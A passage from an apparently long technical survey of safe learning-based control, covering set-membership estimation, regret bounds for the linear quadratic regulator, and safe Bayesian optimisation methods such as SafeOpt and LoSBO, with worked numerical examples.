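| 0.1 | 1 only |
| 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

If the assumed bound on the disturbance is ten times too large, the data don't shrink the controller's uncertainty set at all. Even a bound twice the true value leaves a set wider than the 90% least-squares interval from a single observation, if the engineer knows the disturbance's variance. Before it is limited to the starting range, the remaining interval is 2 × (assumed bound − true bound)/|x| wide, so larger states x make it narrower.

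Estimating the bound from the data has the opposite problem. The natural estimate is the smallest bound under which at least one model fits every observation. This can't exceed the true bound, because the true model fits with disturbances no larger than that. The two observations in the previous section had disturbances of 0.05 and −0.08. The smallest bound that fits them is about 0.065, and it leaves only one model, θ ≈ 0.985. An agent that used this estimate would rule out the true model after two steps and stop guarding against any model but the one left.

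The estimate approaches the true bound at a rate of 1/T, so Li and colleagues add a margin that shrinks at the same rate. They call this variant UCB-SME (for "upper confidence bound" and "set-membership estimation"). For a chosen T, its set contains the true model with a stated probability, and the set's diameter still falls as 1/T, with an extra factor of √n.

In exchange, the agent gives up certainty that the set contains the true model. The guarantee holds at one chosen T, as with the Hoeffding interval for the risky option, so a controller that relies on the set at every step needs a stronger guarantee. The padded bound can also rise from one step to the next if the estimate grows faster than the margin shrinks. The set could then readmit rejected models, which would break the argument that a robust MPC controller always has a safe plan. Intersecting each set with the previous one would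 prevent this, but if the true model were excluded at any step, later sets would exclude it too.

The proven margin also depends on quantities a designer is unlikely to know, including how strongly the data vary and how often the disturbance comes close to its limit.

### The Boeing 747 simulations

Li and colleagues compared the methods on linearised equations for a Boeing 747's longitudinal flight, a common test case in research on learning controllers. The equations have four states and two inputs, so 24 numbers are unknown. The simulated aircraft received random inputs rather than commands from a controller, and a disturbance between −2 and 2 acted on each state at every step. The disturbances were uniform in one experiment and truncated Gaussian in the other, with ten random sequences for each.

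The baseline was the smaller of two published 90% confidence regions for least squares. To compute one of them, Li and colleagues supplied the overall size of the true parameters, which a real engineer would not know. Set-membership estimation with the correct bound still gave smaller sets that shrank faster under both kinds of disturbance, and so did UCB-SME. Li and colleagues report the diameters only as curves. Part of the gap probably comes from the baseline, since the formulas for such regions contain conservative constants and can overstate the uncertainty in least squares estimates.

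They also ran set-membership estimation with bounds 2, 3, 5 and 10 times the true value, and report that the results agreed with their theory. The theory allows a residual diameter proportional to the bound's excess over the true value, so the allowed diameter is nine times as large for the tenfold bound as for the doubled one.

For UCB-SME, the study replaced the proven margin with a rule of thumb. The rule scales with T and the system's dimensions as the proven margin does, and is multiplied by the largest state so far and a tuning constant of 0.01. For the Boeing model, this comes to 2.88 times the largest state so far, divided by T. The padded estimate approached the true bound of 2 from above, as it should. That is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover the rule of thumb, and the same constant could be too small for another system.

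### From smaller sets to better control

A separate test measured how much the faster shrinkage helps a controller. The true system was 1.2x + 0.9u + w, with w uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. A robust adaptive MPC controller had to make x follow a slow wave between −8 and 8 while keeping x and u between −10 and 10. It started with ranges of 1 to 1.2 for the first coefficient and 0.9 to 1.1 for the second, and added a random input of at most 0.01 at each step.

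The controller soon tracked as well as one that knew the true system when it used set-membership estimation, but took longer to do so with least-squares regions. The task suited set-membership estimation because the controller knew the exact disturbance bound and the disturbance was uniform. The wave also kept moving x far from zero. At x = 8, one observation narrows the combined effect of the two coefficients to a range of 0.025 for a given ratio of u to x.

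The rate applies to the exact set, whose description grows with every observation. The controllers in the previous section reduce computation by keeping the number of faces fixed, and Li and colleagues note that the rates of such approximations are unknown. In Lu and colleagues' long simulation, the average side of the set appears to have only halved between step 100 and step 1,000, while a rate of 1/T would have meant a tenfold reduction. Possible reasons include the fixed number of faces and data that varied too little.

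### Other disturbance shapes and nonlinear systems

The original theorem requires the same limit for every component of the disturbance. This rarely holds in a power grid, for example, where wind and solar capacity differ from place to place. Drawing a larger box around the true limits doesn't help, because the bound is loose. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extended the analysis to any convex shape and proved a rate of 1/T for flat-sided shapes when the disturbance is uniform or truncated Gaussian. The disturbance only has to come close to each face somewhere, not to every corner.

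Round shapes have a much weaker guarantee, because a thin slice off a ball contains far less volume than an equally thin slice along a flat face. For a uniform disturbance in a ball, the proven rate is T^(−2/(n + 1)), where n is the number of states. The Boeing model has four states, so its proven rate is T^−0.4, which is slower than least squares. But in Xu and Li's simulations of the Boeing model, the ball did only slightly worse than a flat-sided shape, so the true rate is probably faster than the proven one.

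Musavi, Guo and colleagues proved the same pair of rates for some nonlinear systems in *Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Non-asymptotic Guarantees* (2024). The next state must be a sum of known functions of the state and input, with unknown coefficients, plus a bounded disturbance. The functions must be analytic, as polynomials and sines are. An analytic function cannot be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere, so random inputs reveal something about its coefficient wherever the system is. If a function is zero throughout a region, a system that stays there produces no data about its coefficient.

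Musavi and colleagues observed both rates in simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor. But their runs with truncated Gaussian disturbances don't compare the methods on equal terms, because the cutoff was two standard deviations for set-membership estimation and ten for least squares. With a cutoff of ten, the data for set-membership estimation would almost certainly not have included a disturbance near the cutoff.

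*Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) studies systems in which the state and input multiply each other. The Õ(1/ε) in its title means that reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε observations, which is the same 1/T rate in another form. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) also gives a rate for nonlinear systems but leaves variants of set-membership estimation to future work.

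*Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) does not require the disturbance to be bounded. Its uncertainty set contains the true parameters with high probability after a finite number of observations, even if the noise is Gaussian, and the paper gives conditions under which the set shrinks to the true parameters. The lower bound for Gaussian disturbances still applies, so no such method can guarantee a rate faster than 1/√T for all the noise it allows.

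## The cost of caution in learning to control a linear system

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard problem for measuring how much performance a controller loses while it learns. The next state is again Ax + Bu + w, but the state and input have no hard limits and the disturbance w is Gaussian. At every step the controller incurs a quadratic cost, xᵀQx + uᵀRu, whose weights Q and R the designer chooses. If A and B are known, the best controller is a fixed feedback u = Kx, and the gain K can be found exactly by solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation. A learning controller's regret after T steps is its total cost minus T times the average cost of that best feedback.

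In a one-state example, the next state is θx + bu + w, where θ and b are both 1, and the cost weights x² and u² equally. The best gain is −0.618, which, apart from the disturbance, shrinks the state to 38% of its size at every step. A gain that fails to stabilise the system lets the state and the cost grow without limit, so there is good reason for caution when the controller's model is poor.

### Stabilising every plausible system

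Dean, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, built this caution into a learning algorithm. An optimistic method from 2011 had lower regret in theory, but it had to repeatedly solve an optimisation problem that nobody knew how to solve efficiently. Dean and colleagues' algorithm needs only standard convex optimisation.

The algorithm begins with a controller that is known to stabilise the true system. It then works in epochs, each twice as long as the one before. During each epoch, it keeps the feedback fixed and adds random noise to the input so that it can estimate both A and B from the data. At the end, it estimates the two matrices by least squares, calculates a bound ε on the error in each, and designs the next feedback to stabilise every system within that bound. Set-membership estimation would not work here because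 the disturbance is Gaussian.

Dean and colleagues find the feedback using system-level synthesis, which searches over the system's response instead of over K. The response describes how strongly a disturbance affects the state and the input at each later step. For a given model, the achievable responses satisfy simple linear equations. The response also makes it easy to check the effect of a model error. The check multiplies ε by the response's peak amplification and by √2, to allow for errors in both matrices. If the result is at most some γ below 1, the feedback stabilises the true system, and the square root of its cost is at most 1/(1 − γ) times what the estimated model predicts.

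Each epoch's set comes from that epoch's data alone, so a model can leave the set in one epoch and return in a later one. This would break the safety argument for robust MPC, which relies on an earlier plan staying valid, but here there is no such plan. The formula for ε is hard to use in practice because it contains unknown constants that describe the best controller for the true system. If the designer guesses them too low, the set may not contain the true system, and stability is no longer guaranteed.

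### Where the T^(2/3) comes from

In an epoch of T steps, the algorithm adds noise with variance T^−α, in units of the disturbance's variance, where α has to be chosen. The noise raises the cost of each step in proportion to its variance, so exploration adds about T × T^−α, or T^(1−α), to the total cost of the epoch.

The least-squares error is inversely proportional to √T and to the noise's standard deviation, so it is about T^(−(1−α)/2). Dean and colleagues bound the loss per step by a multiple of this error, so model error adds about T^(1−(1−α)/2) to the regret over an epoch. More noise increases the regret from exploration but reduces the regret from model error. The two grow at the same rate when α = (1 − α)/2, which gives α = 1/3 and regret of about T^(2/3) from each. Because the epochs double in length, the last few account for most of the total, and regret over the whole run also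 grows as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The table shows the costs for T = 1,000,000, before constants. Its last column assumes that the loss grows with the square of the model error:

| α | Noise variance | Model error | Cost of exploration | Cost of model error, linear loss | Cost of model error, quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 |

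Dean and colleagues also proved that their algorithm's expected regret cannot grow more slowly than T^(2/3), because exploration alone adds that much regret (10,000 in the table) however good the feedback is. The result therefore applies to this noise schedule and doesn't establish that every robust design must have such high regret. With only a linear bound on the loss, though, quieter noise would have weakened the guarantee to T^(3/4).

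### Why certainty equivalence does better

Three of the same researchers removed the obstacle a year later. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the loss from certainty equivalence grows only with the square of the model error, once that error is small enough.

The best gain is at the minimum of a smooth cost curve, where the curve is flat. A small error in the model produces a proportionally small error in the gain, which barely changes the cost. In the one-state example, underestimating θ by 0.2 raises the long-run cost 5.5% above the best controller's, and underestimating it by 0.1 raises the cost by 1.3%.

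With a quadratic loss, model error adds about T × 1/(T × T^−α), or T^α, to regret, and exploration still adds T^(1−α). The two terms balance at α = 1/2, so regret grows as √T. After a million steps that is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for the robust algorithm. The certainty-equivalent controller achieves this with a model about three times less accurate, because it does less exploration to learn details that hardly affect its loss.

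Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, showed that no algorithm can improve on √T regret in general. Other researchers had conjectured that regret could grow as slowly as log T, because quadratic losses allow this in many simpler learning problems. The obstacle is that data gathered under the best gain do not fully identify the system. At a gain of −0.618, which is best for the one-state example, a system with b = 1.2 and θ ≈ 1.12 behaves exactly like that example, but its own best gain is about −0.65. A controller can tell the two systems apart only by departing from −0.618. A controller that always applied u = −x could not separate θ from b for the same reason.

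Simchowitz and Foster also showed that, for a system with n states and k inputs, the lowest achievable regret grows as √(k²nT), and that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves this rate. For the Boeing model, which has four states and two inputs, the factor multiplying √T is 4, compared with about 15 in Mania and colleagues' bound, ignoring other constants.

Regret can grow more slowly when the designer knows part of the system. For example, it can be logarithmic if B is known. *Controller Identifiability* (2026) attributes the faster growth to changes in the model that cannot be detected under the best feedback but alter which feedback is best. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) covers cases without this problem, where regret under certainty equivalence grows only like a power of log T.

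### When robust design stops paying

The theorems for certainty equivalence apply only when the controller already has a good model. Simchowitz and Foster require the error in each matrix to be below 1/(54‖P‖⁵), where P is the solution of the Riccati equation. In the one-state example, P is 1.618 and the limit is 0.0017. Mania and colleagues quote a condition for robust synthesis that allows errors up to 0.076 in the same example. If the error shrinks as 1/√T, reducing it from 0.076 to 0.0017 takes about 2,000 times as much data. At 0.0017, the certainty-equivalence bound allows an extra cost of 1.1% and the robust bound allows 4.4%, so certainty equivalence has the better guarantee once the error is small enough for its theorem to apply.

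Both limits are very conservative for this example, where an error of 0.2 did little harm, but errors can be dangerous on harder systems. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017), by the team behind the 2018 algorithm, tested controllers designed from separate batches of data. After 60 short experiments, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the system in only about 80 of 100 trials. When it succeeded, it often outperformed the robust controllers.

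An exact calculation for the one-state system gives a better idea of when caution is worthwhile. Suppose the controller knows b, estimates θ at 1, and has an interval around that estimate. The max-min gain is the one with the lowest worst-case cost over the interval. Extra cost is relative to the best gain for the true θ:

| Interval for θ | Max-min gain | Extra cost of max-min if θ is 1 | Extra cost of certainty equivalence if θ is at the top |
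|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | −1.00 | 24% | 137% |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | −0.79 | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.70 | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.95 to 1.05 | −0.66 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

With the widest interval, caution causes a 24% loss when the estimate is right but avoids nearly all of a 137% loss when θ is 1.5. With the narrowest, caution hardly matters either way. The loss from caution falls roughly with the square of the interval's width. Max-min over an interval differs from Dean and colleagues' synthesis, but the calculation suggests that their linear bound overstates the loss from robustness once the model is good.

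Mania and colleagues point to evidence for this in the 2017 experiments. One of the robust procedures guaranteed stability but did not limit the loss of performance. When the error bound was small, the stability constraint no longer affected the solution, and the procedure in effect produced the certainty-equivalent controller. Lorenzen and colleagues' robust MPC likewise uses its uncertainty set only for safety.

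For larger errors, Mania and colleagues themselves recommend robust control. Their bound for certainty equivalence contains the 15th power of a number describing the size of the system's matrices, while the corresponding robust bound contains only its square. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019), a tutorial, therefore presents the T^(2/3) argument as a result for "moderate uncertainty".

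### The 2018 experiments

Dean and colleagues compared their algorithm with an optimistic method, certainty equivalence and Thompson sampling, which picks a model at random from the confidence region and acts as if it were true. The test system had three weakly connected states that would each grow by about 1% a step without control. The objective weighted state errors ten times as heavily as inputs. Before each of the 500 runs, every method received 100 steps of data from a stabilising controller, which did not count towards regret.

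The four methods had very similar regret, which the paper reports only as curves. The robust algorithm did better on another measure, the long-run cost of stopping learning at a given epoch and using that epoch's controller forever. An engineer who might have to switch off learning early therefore has some reason to prefer the robust algorithm. The results were similar on a second system, which was strongly unstable and had 250 steps of initial data.

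These comparisons provide little evidence about how T^(2/3) regret compares with √T regret, because the certainty-equivalent controller used the robust algorithm's noise schedule instead of the less noisy one that gives √T. In the appendix, the noise's standard deviation, rather than its variance, is proportional to T^(−1/3). Unless this is a misprint, exploration faded faster than in either row of the earlier table. Dean and colleagues also gave the methods the true estimation errors, which a real controller could not have, in place of calculated bounds. When they inflated these errors, regret rose only modestly.

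Robust synthesis can also handle limits on the state, which the basic LQR problem leaves out. Dean and colleagues illustrated this with an example inspired by a server farm that must forecast demand. The controller was given the farm's dynamics but had to learn how the stream of incoming jobs evolved. The objective penalized inputs 1,000 times as heavily as state errors, so a controller that only minimized this objective would let the state drift far from its target.

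Dean and colleagues added a constraint that limits how much the disturbances can move the state. With their settings, it keeps every state within five times the largest random shock to demand if the error bound is correct. Gaussian shocks have no largest value, so over a finite run the guarantee can hold only with high probability. In 500 trials, the constrained controller kept states much smaller than the large ones the unconstrained controller produced, though the paper again gives the sizes only in a plot.

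### Early protection with √T regret

A controller can be cautious at first and still achieve √T regret. Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm keeps its initial stabilising controller until its estimates are accurate enough, then switches to certainty equivalence. *Rate-matching the regret lower-bound in the linear quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics* (2022) uses certainty equivalence almost from the start. Its algorithm returns to the stabilising controller at any step t where the state grows beyond a multiple of log t or the calculated gain is too large.

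Both algorithms need to be given a stabilising controller. *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory* (2020) learns one from data. Its algorithm explores, builds an ellipsoid of plausible systems around its estimate, and searches for a single controller that stabilises all of them. It uses robust design only until the system is under control.

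Fisher and Annaswamy (2025), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, removed the need for an initial stabilising controller for systems in which the unknown part of the dynamics acts only where the inputs do, so that the right input could cancel it. The designer must still supply a stable model for the controller to imitate and a set that contains the unknown parameters. As data arrive, the algorithm intersects that set with a confidence region, which contains the true parameters at every step with a chosen probability. It also adjusts a separate estimate within the set after each prediction error. This keeps the system stable even without exploration. The algorithm adds exploratory sine waves, whose amplitude fades over time, only to approach the best gain, and with them regret grows as √T.

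In 1,000 simulated runs on a three-state system like Dean and colleagues', Fisher and Annaswamy's algorithm matched ordinary certainty equivalence when the initial controller was stabilising. When the initial controller wasn't stabilising, the algorithm stabilised the system quickly, while the older methods, including one based on system-level synthesis, performed very poorly at the start before eventually stabilising it. Fisher and Annaswamy's algorithm never plans for the worst model in its set, so its early protection comes from fast adaptation.

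Limits on the state make √T regret harder to achieve. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) warns that simply adding constraints to an unconstrained learning algorithm can leave it without a valid plan or make it break a limit. For systems with one state and one input, *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) gives an algorithm that is safe with high probability and has √T regret. For larger systems, the best earlier result was T^(2/3) regret.

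Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, achieved √T regret for larger systems by being optimistic about cost and pessimistic about safety. At the start of each phase, their algorithm finds the policy with the lowest cost under the most favourable plausible model. It then mixes in enough of a known safe policy to meet the constraints with a margin for model error. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, so the algorithm can use more of the optimistic policy.

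The guarantee is weaker than robust MPC's. Because the disturbances are Gaussian, each constraint holds at every step only with a chosen probability. The algorithm must also start with a safe policy, one that stabilises the system and meets the constraints with some margin. Hutchinson and colleagues note that parts of their analysis do not apply directly to constraints that must hold for every possible disturbance.

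## Searching for better settings without crossing a safety limit

Hutchinson and colleagues' controller is optimistic about cost and pessimistic about safety. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) had already combined optimism and pessimism in SafeOpt, an algorithm for systems whose equations are unknown. The task is to find the best setting of a machine or a therapy when the only way to learn how well a setting performs is to try it, and no trial may perform below a safety limit. One of their examples is electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful.

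SafeOpt's uncertainty set contains functions that could describe how performance depends on the setting. The user must supply at least one setting known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast performance can change from one setting to the next. Without some such limit, a trial at one setting would give no information about nearby settings.

### A prediction with an error band

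A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from a few noisy measurements. It treats the function's values as random variables and assumes that values at nearby settings are strongly correlated. A formula called the kernel specifies how the correlation falls with distance. The model uses the measurements to calculate a prediction and a standard deviation for every setting, including untried ones. SafeOpt draws a band that extends a chosen number of standard deviations above and below the prediction. The band widens with distance from the measured settings.

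In a small example, a dial has settings from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.1. Performance must not fall below 0, and it changes by at most 0.4 per unit of the dial. Each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Before any reading, the model predicts 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between two settings a distance d apart is exp(−d²/8). The band extends two standard deviations either side. Setting 4 is known to be safe, and a first trial there gives a reading of 1.01:

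| Setting | Prediction | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.88 | −0.07 | 1.84 |
| 6 | 0.61 | −0.99 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 0.14 | −1.85 | 2.12 |

### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt first works out which settings it may try. Before taking a reading at setting 4, it could use only that setting. The reading shows that performance there is at least 0.80. Because performance changes by at most 0.4 per unit, it can't fall below 0 within two units of setting 4, so the algorithm certifies every setting from 2 to 6 as safe.

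It then uses the upper edge to find the certified settings worth trying. A setting is a potential maximiser if its upper edge is at least as high as the highest lower edge among the certified settings, because it could then be the best of them. A setting is a potential expander if a result at its upper edge would certify at least one new setting. After one reading, every setting from 2 to 6 is both.

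SafeOpt picks the candidate with the widest band. Here settings 2 and 6 tie. Suppose it tries 6 and measures 1.5. The lower edge at 6 rises from −0.99 to 1.29, which certifies settings up to 3.2 units away and expands the safe set from 2–6 to 2–9.2. Setting 4 can no longer be the best, since its upper edge of 1.20 is below the lower edge at 6, but it remains a potential expander because a true value near 1.20 would certify settings below 2. SafeOpt next tries 9.2, where the band is now widest.

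The pessimist in the safe-or-risky example could learn about the risky option only by trying it. In SafeOpt, the slope limit lets a trial at one setting provide evidence about nearby settings, so the agent can gather data without leaving the safe set.

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule, which tries the certified setting whose confidence interval for performance has the highest upper edge. They ran both on 100 random functions over a grid of 2,500 settings, with 100 safe starting points per function. Like SafeOpt, the simpler rule was very unlikely to break the limit, but it sometimes got stuck at a local optimum. It neglected poorly performing settings at the boundary of the safe set, where trials could have led to better ones. When the rule was not restricted to certified settings, it often broke the limit.

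### The theorem and its limits

The safety argument assumes that the band contains the true function. If it does, performance at a certified setting is no worse than the band's lower edge, and the slope limit extends the guarantee to neighbouring settings. SafeOpt intersects each new band with the earlier ones, so the sets are nested, as in robust MPC. The lower edges therefore never fall, and a certified setting stays certified even if it was certified in error.

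Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the run is safe. Unlike the single-look Hoeffding interval, this guarantee covers all trials and settings at once. It requires bounded noise and a band that extends √β standard deviations either side of the predicted mean, where β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ). Here t is the trial number, γ is the most information that t trials could give about the function, and B bounds the function's complexity.

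The theorem also says how long the search takes. After t* trials, SafeOpt's recommended setting is within ε of the best it could safely reach, where t* is the smallest t for which

t / (βγ) ≥ C(N + 1) / ε².

N is the number of settings that would be reachable from the start if there were no noise, and C depends on the noise. The proof divides the run into stages during which the safe set stays the same. Within each stage, the bands narrow. Once every expander's band is narrower than ε, either the next trial enlarges the set or the algorithm has already certified everything it can reach at that accuracy.

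The bound shows that SafeOpt eventually finds a good setting, but it is far too loose for planning how many trials to run. For the dial, with about 80 reachable settings, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, t* is more than a quadrillion (10¹⁵) trials. *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) later gave the first bounds showing that regret in this kind of problem can grow more slowly than the number of trials.

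The best reachable setting may not be the best safe one. Suppose that performance on the dial falls below 0 between settings 10 and 12, then climbs to 1.9 at 17. SafeOpt will never get from setting 4 to 17, because it would have to certify the unsafe settings in between. Even a dip that stays safe can block the search. If performance falls only to 0.05 but the algorithm learns values only to within 0.1, it can't certify the bottom of the dip, so it can't cross. More trials on the near side don't help, so this excess caution is permanent. *GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt to search for the global optimum.

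### Tuning a quadrotor and other hardware

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data as well as random functions. One data set came from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 126 electrode configurations. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable configurations, while an optimistic algorithm without the safety limit soon chose an unsafe one. But no animal received a stimulation that SafeOpt had chosen.

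*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) gave the first demonstration on a real robot. The algorithm tuned two gains of the controller that moves a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 along one horizontal axis. Each trial was a five-second flight in which the drone had to shift its position by one metre, and the score penalised position errors, other unwanted motion and control effort. The algorithm started from a stable but poor controller and could choose from 10,000 combinations of gains, including some that would certainly cause a crash.

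The safety limit was a minimum score, based on the starting controller's cost with a 5% gap. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that without this gap, the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring gains. They reasoned that an unstable controller would score far worse over a long enough flight, so the limit would also screen out unstable controllers.

In 30 flights the algorithm tried no gains below the safety limit and found a controller with a smooth, fast response. The first few trials stayed close to the starting gains, later ones spread across the safe region, and the last ones clustered around the best gains. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser, which uses the same kind of prediction without the safety rule, would have started with a pair of gains that makes the drone unstable.

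Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the slope limit, which they considered one more number to tune. They certified a setting whenever the band's lower edge at that setting was above the safety limit. On the dial, this rule would certify only 3.1 to 4.9 after the first reading, compared with 2 to 6 under the slope limit. Safety then depended entirely on the band, whose width they fixed at two standard deviations instead of using the theorem's formula.

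*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety constraints, which can be measured separately from the score. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022) reports promising results on two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institut in Switzerland, with up to 16 parameters and more than 200 constraints. Its version of the method also limits how far a setting can move in one step.

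### How wide the band must be

For the dial, the theorem's formula gives a band of more than 130 standard deviations after the first reading, even before adding B. The lower edge at setting 4 would be about −12 or lower, so SafeOpt could not certify any new settings. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, typically two, three or four standard deviations. None of these choices keeps the theorem's guarantee.

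SafeOpt needs its confidence band to contain one fixed function at every setting. A band of two standard deviations gives 95% confidence only for one setting at a time, and only if the function is a random draw from the model. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions and 10,000 noisy data sets for each, and checked whether a band of this width contained the whole function. It failed to in 27% of cases on average. The failure rate varied widely between functions, so for some functions the band would fail much more often than average.

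Fiedler and colleagues then ran SafeOpt with a much tighter formula that keeps the guarantee. This formula still needs a bound on the function's RKHS norm, a measure of its complexity. A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is the family of functions that a kernel generates. The simplest functions in this family are weighted sums of bumps with the kernel's shape. If the bumps have weights aᵢ and centres xᵢ, the squared norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j, where k is the kernel. On the dial, a single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1, and taller or more jagged functions have larger norms.

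Each unit of the assumed norm widens the band by one standard deviation on each side. For the dial, at 95% confidence, the multiplier after the first reading is the assumed norm plus 3.9:

| Width of the band | Settings certified after the first reading |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Formula, norm at most 1 | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| Formula, norm at most 3 | 3.3 to 4.7 |
| Formula, norm at most 5 | 3.8 to 4.2 |
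| Formula, norm at most 10 | 4.0 only |

With an assumed norm of 10, SafeOpt would need about three readings at setting 4 before it could try anything else.

Measurements can give a lower bound on the norm, but not an upper bound. Any function that equals 1 at setting 4 and 1.5 at setting 6 has a norm of at least 1.5, but one that also dips sharply at setting 15 could have a far larger norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound.

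They measured the consequences on 100 random functions with a true norm of 10. Each method had 20 trials per run and 10,000 runs per function. The versions that used the formula were set to a failure probability of 1%. Final performance is how far the recommended setting had climbed from the safety limit towards the function's true maximum:

| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
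|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (Fiedler and colleagues' alternative) | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The guarantee limits the violation rate to 1% for each function separately. With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average rate across functions was below 1%, but the rate on the worst function was 13 times that limit. Assuming twice the correct norm kept every run safe but left two-thirds of them unable to start.

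The quadrotor flights are consistent with these results. Even on the worst function, a band of two standard deviations gave a clean run 71% of the time, so one clean run on one drone is weak evidence of safety. Fiedler and colleagues accept that SafeOpt has worked well in many applications. They conclude that in practice it is cautious, which may be good enough when a failed trial does little harm, but that it does not enforce a hard limit.

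### Certifying settings from the slope alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, decides which settings are safe without using the Gaussian process. It needs the slope limit L, which the original SafeOpt already used, and a bound E on the size of the noise. After a reading y, it certifies as safe every setting within a distance (y − safety limit − E)/L of the measured setting. If both bounds are correct, true performance at the measured setting is at least y − E and falls by at most L per unit of distance, so every trial is certain to be safe.

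On the dial, with noise of at most 0.2, the reading of 1.01 certifies settings from 2 to 6, and the reading of 1.5 extends the range to 9.2. These happen to be the same sets that SafeOpt certified with its band of two standard deviations. When a setting has repeated readings, LoSBO uses the highest, whose noise came closest to +E, rather than the average. Similarly, extreme disturbances are the most informative in set-membership estimation.

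LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified setting to try, but errors in that model can only waste trials. The user can therefore choose a narrow band, or adjust it during the run, to speed up the search. This freedom probably explains why LoSBO outperformed SafeOpt even when SafeOpt had the correct norm. LoSBO used a band of two standard deviations, which was too narrow to be valid but encouraged exploration.

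For the comparison, Fiedler and colleagues calculated LoSBO's slope limit from the true function, which a user would not know, and added 10%. They gave SafeOpt the same limit. They argue that engineers can judge a maximum rate of change much more easily than an RKHS norm, which seems right, but the experiments don't test how well engineers do so. Estimating the slope from data doesn't solve the problem, because the trials needed for the estimate must already be safe. If either bound is too small, LoSBO's safety is no longer certain.

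LoSBO also lacks a proof that it finds the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, though they saw no such cases. Both LoSBO and SafeOpt search a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. A further variant avoids the grid by searching within the certified regions, and Fiedler and colleagues tried it on problems with up to ten parameters.

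### Estimating the norm from data

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) keeps SafeOpt's reliance on the norm but estimates it during the search. The algorithm generates many random functions that fit the readings so far up to noise, calculates the norm of each, and uses one of the largest as its bound. A neural network trained on artificial examples supplies a second estimate, which can raise the bound but not lower it. For 99% confidence that the bound holds with probability at least 95%, the method needs at least 130 random functions, and with exactly 130 it can discard only the largest norm.

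The guarantee assumes that the true function's norm is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The designer chooses that distribution, including the range of the random weights. If the real system is more jagged than the random functions tend to be, the bound can be too small without any sign in the data. Instead of guessing a norm, the user must trust the method for generating functions, and it isn't obvious that an engineer can judge that more easily. Tokmak and colleagues report better safety and performance than existing methods in tests that included simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum. They also estimate separate norms for small regions, which can be lower than the norm for the whole range and so allow faster exploration.

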